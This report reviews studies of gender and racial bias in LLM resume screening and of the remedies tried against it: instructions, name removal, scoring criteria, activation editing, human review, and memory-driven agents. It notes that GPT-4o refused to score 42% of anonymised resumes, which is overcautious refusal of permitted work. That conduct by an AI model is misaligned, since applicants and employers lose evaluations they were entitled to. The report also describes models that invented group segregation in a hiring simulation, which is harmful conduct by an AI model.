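Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, compared two remedies, giving the model an instruction and removing the applicant's name. They converted 60 American resumes into the standard Japanese format and paired each with 12 male and 12 female names. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B scored the applicants from 1 to 10 for jobs such as finance manager and nurse.

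Applicants with female names scored 0.162 points higher on average, and the difference was significant in every model except Llama. An instruction in Japanese to disregard the name and gender completely had no significant effect. It reduced the gap by an estimated 0.023 points, although the gap grew in Llama. Even the upper limit of the confidence interval, a reduction of 0.068 points, is less than half of the original gap.

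Automatically removing names eliminated nearly all of the gap, but the design guaranteed this result. The two versions of each resume differed only in the name, so without it the model received the same text twice. Even then, 17% of the pairs got different scores, although the researchers had set the temperature to zero. The test shows that the software found every name, but it can't show how well name removal works on real resumes, where a man's and a woman's applications differ in other ways.

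Removing names also caused an unexpected problem. The software replaced each name with a tag marking a private person, and GPT-4o refused to evaluate 42% of the resumes with this tag. An employer who didn't check for refusals might lose those applicants.

Other cues remain after the name is removed. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymised resumes, choosing either historically Black colleges (Howard and Morehouse) or mostly White ones (Georgetown and Emory). Models favoured the applicants from the Black colleges. Hoffstedde and colleagues also cite research in which hobbies and languages introduced bias into anonymised resumes. An employer could remove these details too, but some of them are qualifications. Deleting Maria's Spanish and her presidency of a Hispanic nurses' association, for example, would hide a useful nursing skill and her leadership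 experience.

Fixed scoring criteria leave the information in and tell the model how to use it. They don't seem to be enough by themselves. In the Japanese study, the models had to score role relevance, professional experience and cultural fit separately, as well as give an overall score, and women's names still got higher scores. The study didn't test the models without criteria, so the gap might have been larger without them. In the audit by Roy and colleagues, numerical scores had an advantage over pass-or-fail decisions, but this is evidence about validity and doesn't show whether criteria reduce bias.

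### Editing race and gender inside the model

As a model processes an application, it represents each token as a long list of numbers called activations, which it recalculates at every layer. Researchers have found that many concepts correspond to a direction in the space of these numbers. If race has such a direction, an engineer can remove most of its influence without finding every name and college that signals it.

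Karvonen and Marks looked for these directions with short invented scenarios about decisions such as hiring and lending. At each layer, they averaged the activations for text about White people and for text about Black people, then took the difference between the two averages. They rescaled the difference so that unusually variable numbers wouldn't dominate it, and did the same for gender. During screening, they changed each activation v as follows:

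v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

Here u is the direction for race or gender, scaled to length 1. The product v · u measures how far the activation lies along that direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. Suppose applications with White names average 3 on the race direction and those with Black names average 1 (invented figures), so b is 2. The edit subtracts 0.8 from an activation at 2.8 and adds 0.9 to one at 1.1, so both end up at 2. It doesn't change anything at right angles to u, which ideally includes the information about the applicant's skills.

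The edit reduced racial and gender gaps in the four open models to below 2.5 points in every setting, and usually below 1 point. It also reduced the bias from college affiliations, even though the directions came from scenarios that signalled race in other ways. This suggests the models inferred race from the colleges. The table shows scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and the share of applicants accepted in the realistic hiring task.

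| Model | Exam score before and after | Applicants accepted before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9%, 79.8% | 39.7%, 32.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7%, 75.2% | 79.6%, 79.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3%, 76.2% | 83.1%, 86.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2%, 69.5% | 53.5%, 67.0% |

General ability fell very slightly in two models but by nearly four points in the smallest model. An earlier version of the edit, which set the value along the direction to zero instead of the midpoint, left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

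The edit raised Gemma 3 12B's acceptance rate by 13.5 points, which is more than correcting bias can explain. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance rates mainly to that correction. But if two groups are the same size, closing the gap by moving their rates toward each other changes the overall rate by at most half the gap. The largest gap they mention for any combination of model and prompt is 15 points, so closing it could change the overall rate by at most 7.5. The edit must also have made the model more lenient, and an employer who used it would have to reset the cut-off.

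The method's biggest practical limitation is that an employer renting GPT-4o can't edit its activations, although OpenAI could. The experiment covered only Black and White men and women applying in one occupational field. Karvonen and Marks cite an earlier attempt on two smaller models that roughly halved racial bias but transferred poorly to other prompts. Still, the newer method has produced the best result so far for any hiring remedy that leaves the application intact. The worst remaining gaps would exceed the one-point limit that the hospitals set for their nursing agent, but the typical ones would fall within it.

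### Overcorrection

A remedy overcorrects when it pushes the output past the standard it was meant to reach. Instructions and post-training are prone to this because they usually push the output in one direction. The edit to the midpoint has a target, so it is less likely to overshoot. Van der Linden and colleagues suspect overcorrection in the occupations where models replaced a male majority with a female one. The hiring results may have a similar cause.

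An auditor who checks only the measure that a remedy targets can easily miss overcorrection. Google's tuning of Gemini for diversity seems to have worked on racial variety, which was close to the real workforce's, but the racial mix was wrong. At the median occupation, Gemini's share of White workers was 44 points too low, the largest shortfall of the four models in that audit. Its share of Black workers was also too low, by about 11 points, the same as in the other models.

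### Does a human reviewer catch the bias?

Many employers and lawmakers rely on a person to make the final decision. Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested this safeguard in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025) with 528 Americans, who completed 1,526 usable screening tasks. In each task, participants had four minutes to read five resumes and choose three people to interview. Four candidates were about equally qualified, two of them White and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was clearly unqualified. All five had men's names, and the resumes also mentioned ethnic or racial associations.

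Participants had to pick three people, so anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to favour one group. They chose first without advice, then with simulated AI recommendations that were balanced, moderately biased or completely one-sided. The moderate bias was based on how often real models preferred White candidates, or on the reverse of those rates. The figures below are the percentages of recommendations and of participants' choices that favoured White candidates.

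| Recommendations | High-status jobs: AI | High-status jobs: people | Low-status jobs: AI | Low-status jobs: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Balanced | 50% | 48.8% | 50% | 53.7% |
| Moderately pro-White | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
| Moderately against | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
| Entirely pro-White | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
| Entirely against | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

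When the recommendations were moderately biased, participants' choices were statistically indistinguishable from them. When the recommendations were completely one-sided, participants resisted a little, but most still followed them. Distrust offered limited protection, since even among participants who rated the recommendations as poor, recommendations entirely against White candidates for high-status jobs lowered the preference for those candidates by about 45 points.

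When four candidates are equally good, a recommendation is a reasonable way to break the tie and no single choice looks wrong, so the participants weren't careless to follow it. The experiment therefore can't show that reviewers would reject a clearly better applicant on biased advice, but a small bias in a model matters most when candidates are closely matched. The participants were also recruited online for a hypothetical task, so professional recruiters might behave differently.

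Some participants took an implicit association test before the screening task. In this test, the speed at which people sort words and pictures indicates how strongly they link race with status. Taking it first was associated with a rise of about 13% in choices that went against stereotypes. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) suggests that including such tests in hiring training may help. The evidence is thin, because none of the specific before-and-after comparisons was significant and people's test scores didn't predict their choices. Perhaps the test alerted participants that the study was about race.

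A more promising safeguard might be to have reviewers record their own choice before they see the model's. Without advice, the participants showed no significant racial preference. This would use up most of the time the software was supposed to save, and reviewers might still change their minds once they see the model's choice.

### Agents that learn from their own decisions

All the hiring experiments above treated each decision separately. An agent with a memory can also develop a bias from the outcomes of its own decisions. If the first two nurses from one college happen to do badly, it may stop recommending that college's graduates and so never see the evidence that would correct the mistake. Removing names wouldn't prevent this, nor would training on perfectly unbiased text.

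The closest test so far is a hiring simulation described in SocialTalent's *AI Doesn't Just Inherit Hiring Bias, It Invents New Ones*. It used four fictional ethnic groups with identical chances of success, so the models couldn't have learned stereotypes about them in training. The models still segregated the groups into different jobs, about 65% more strongly than people had in the psychology experiment the simulation was based on. OpenAI's o3 came close to the maximum segregation score.

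This was one artificial scenario, but the hospitals could test for the same effect by running their agent on the same applications twice, once with its memory intact and once with the memory cleared after each applicant. If a gap appeared only in the first run, clearing the memory would remove it, but would also prevent the agent from learning anything useful from past hires.
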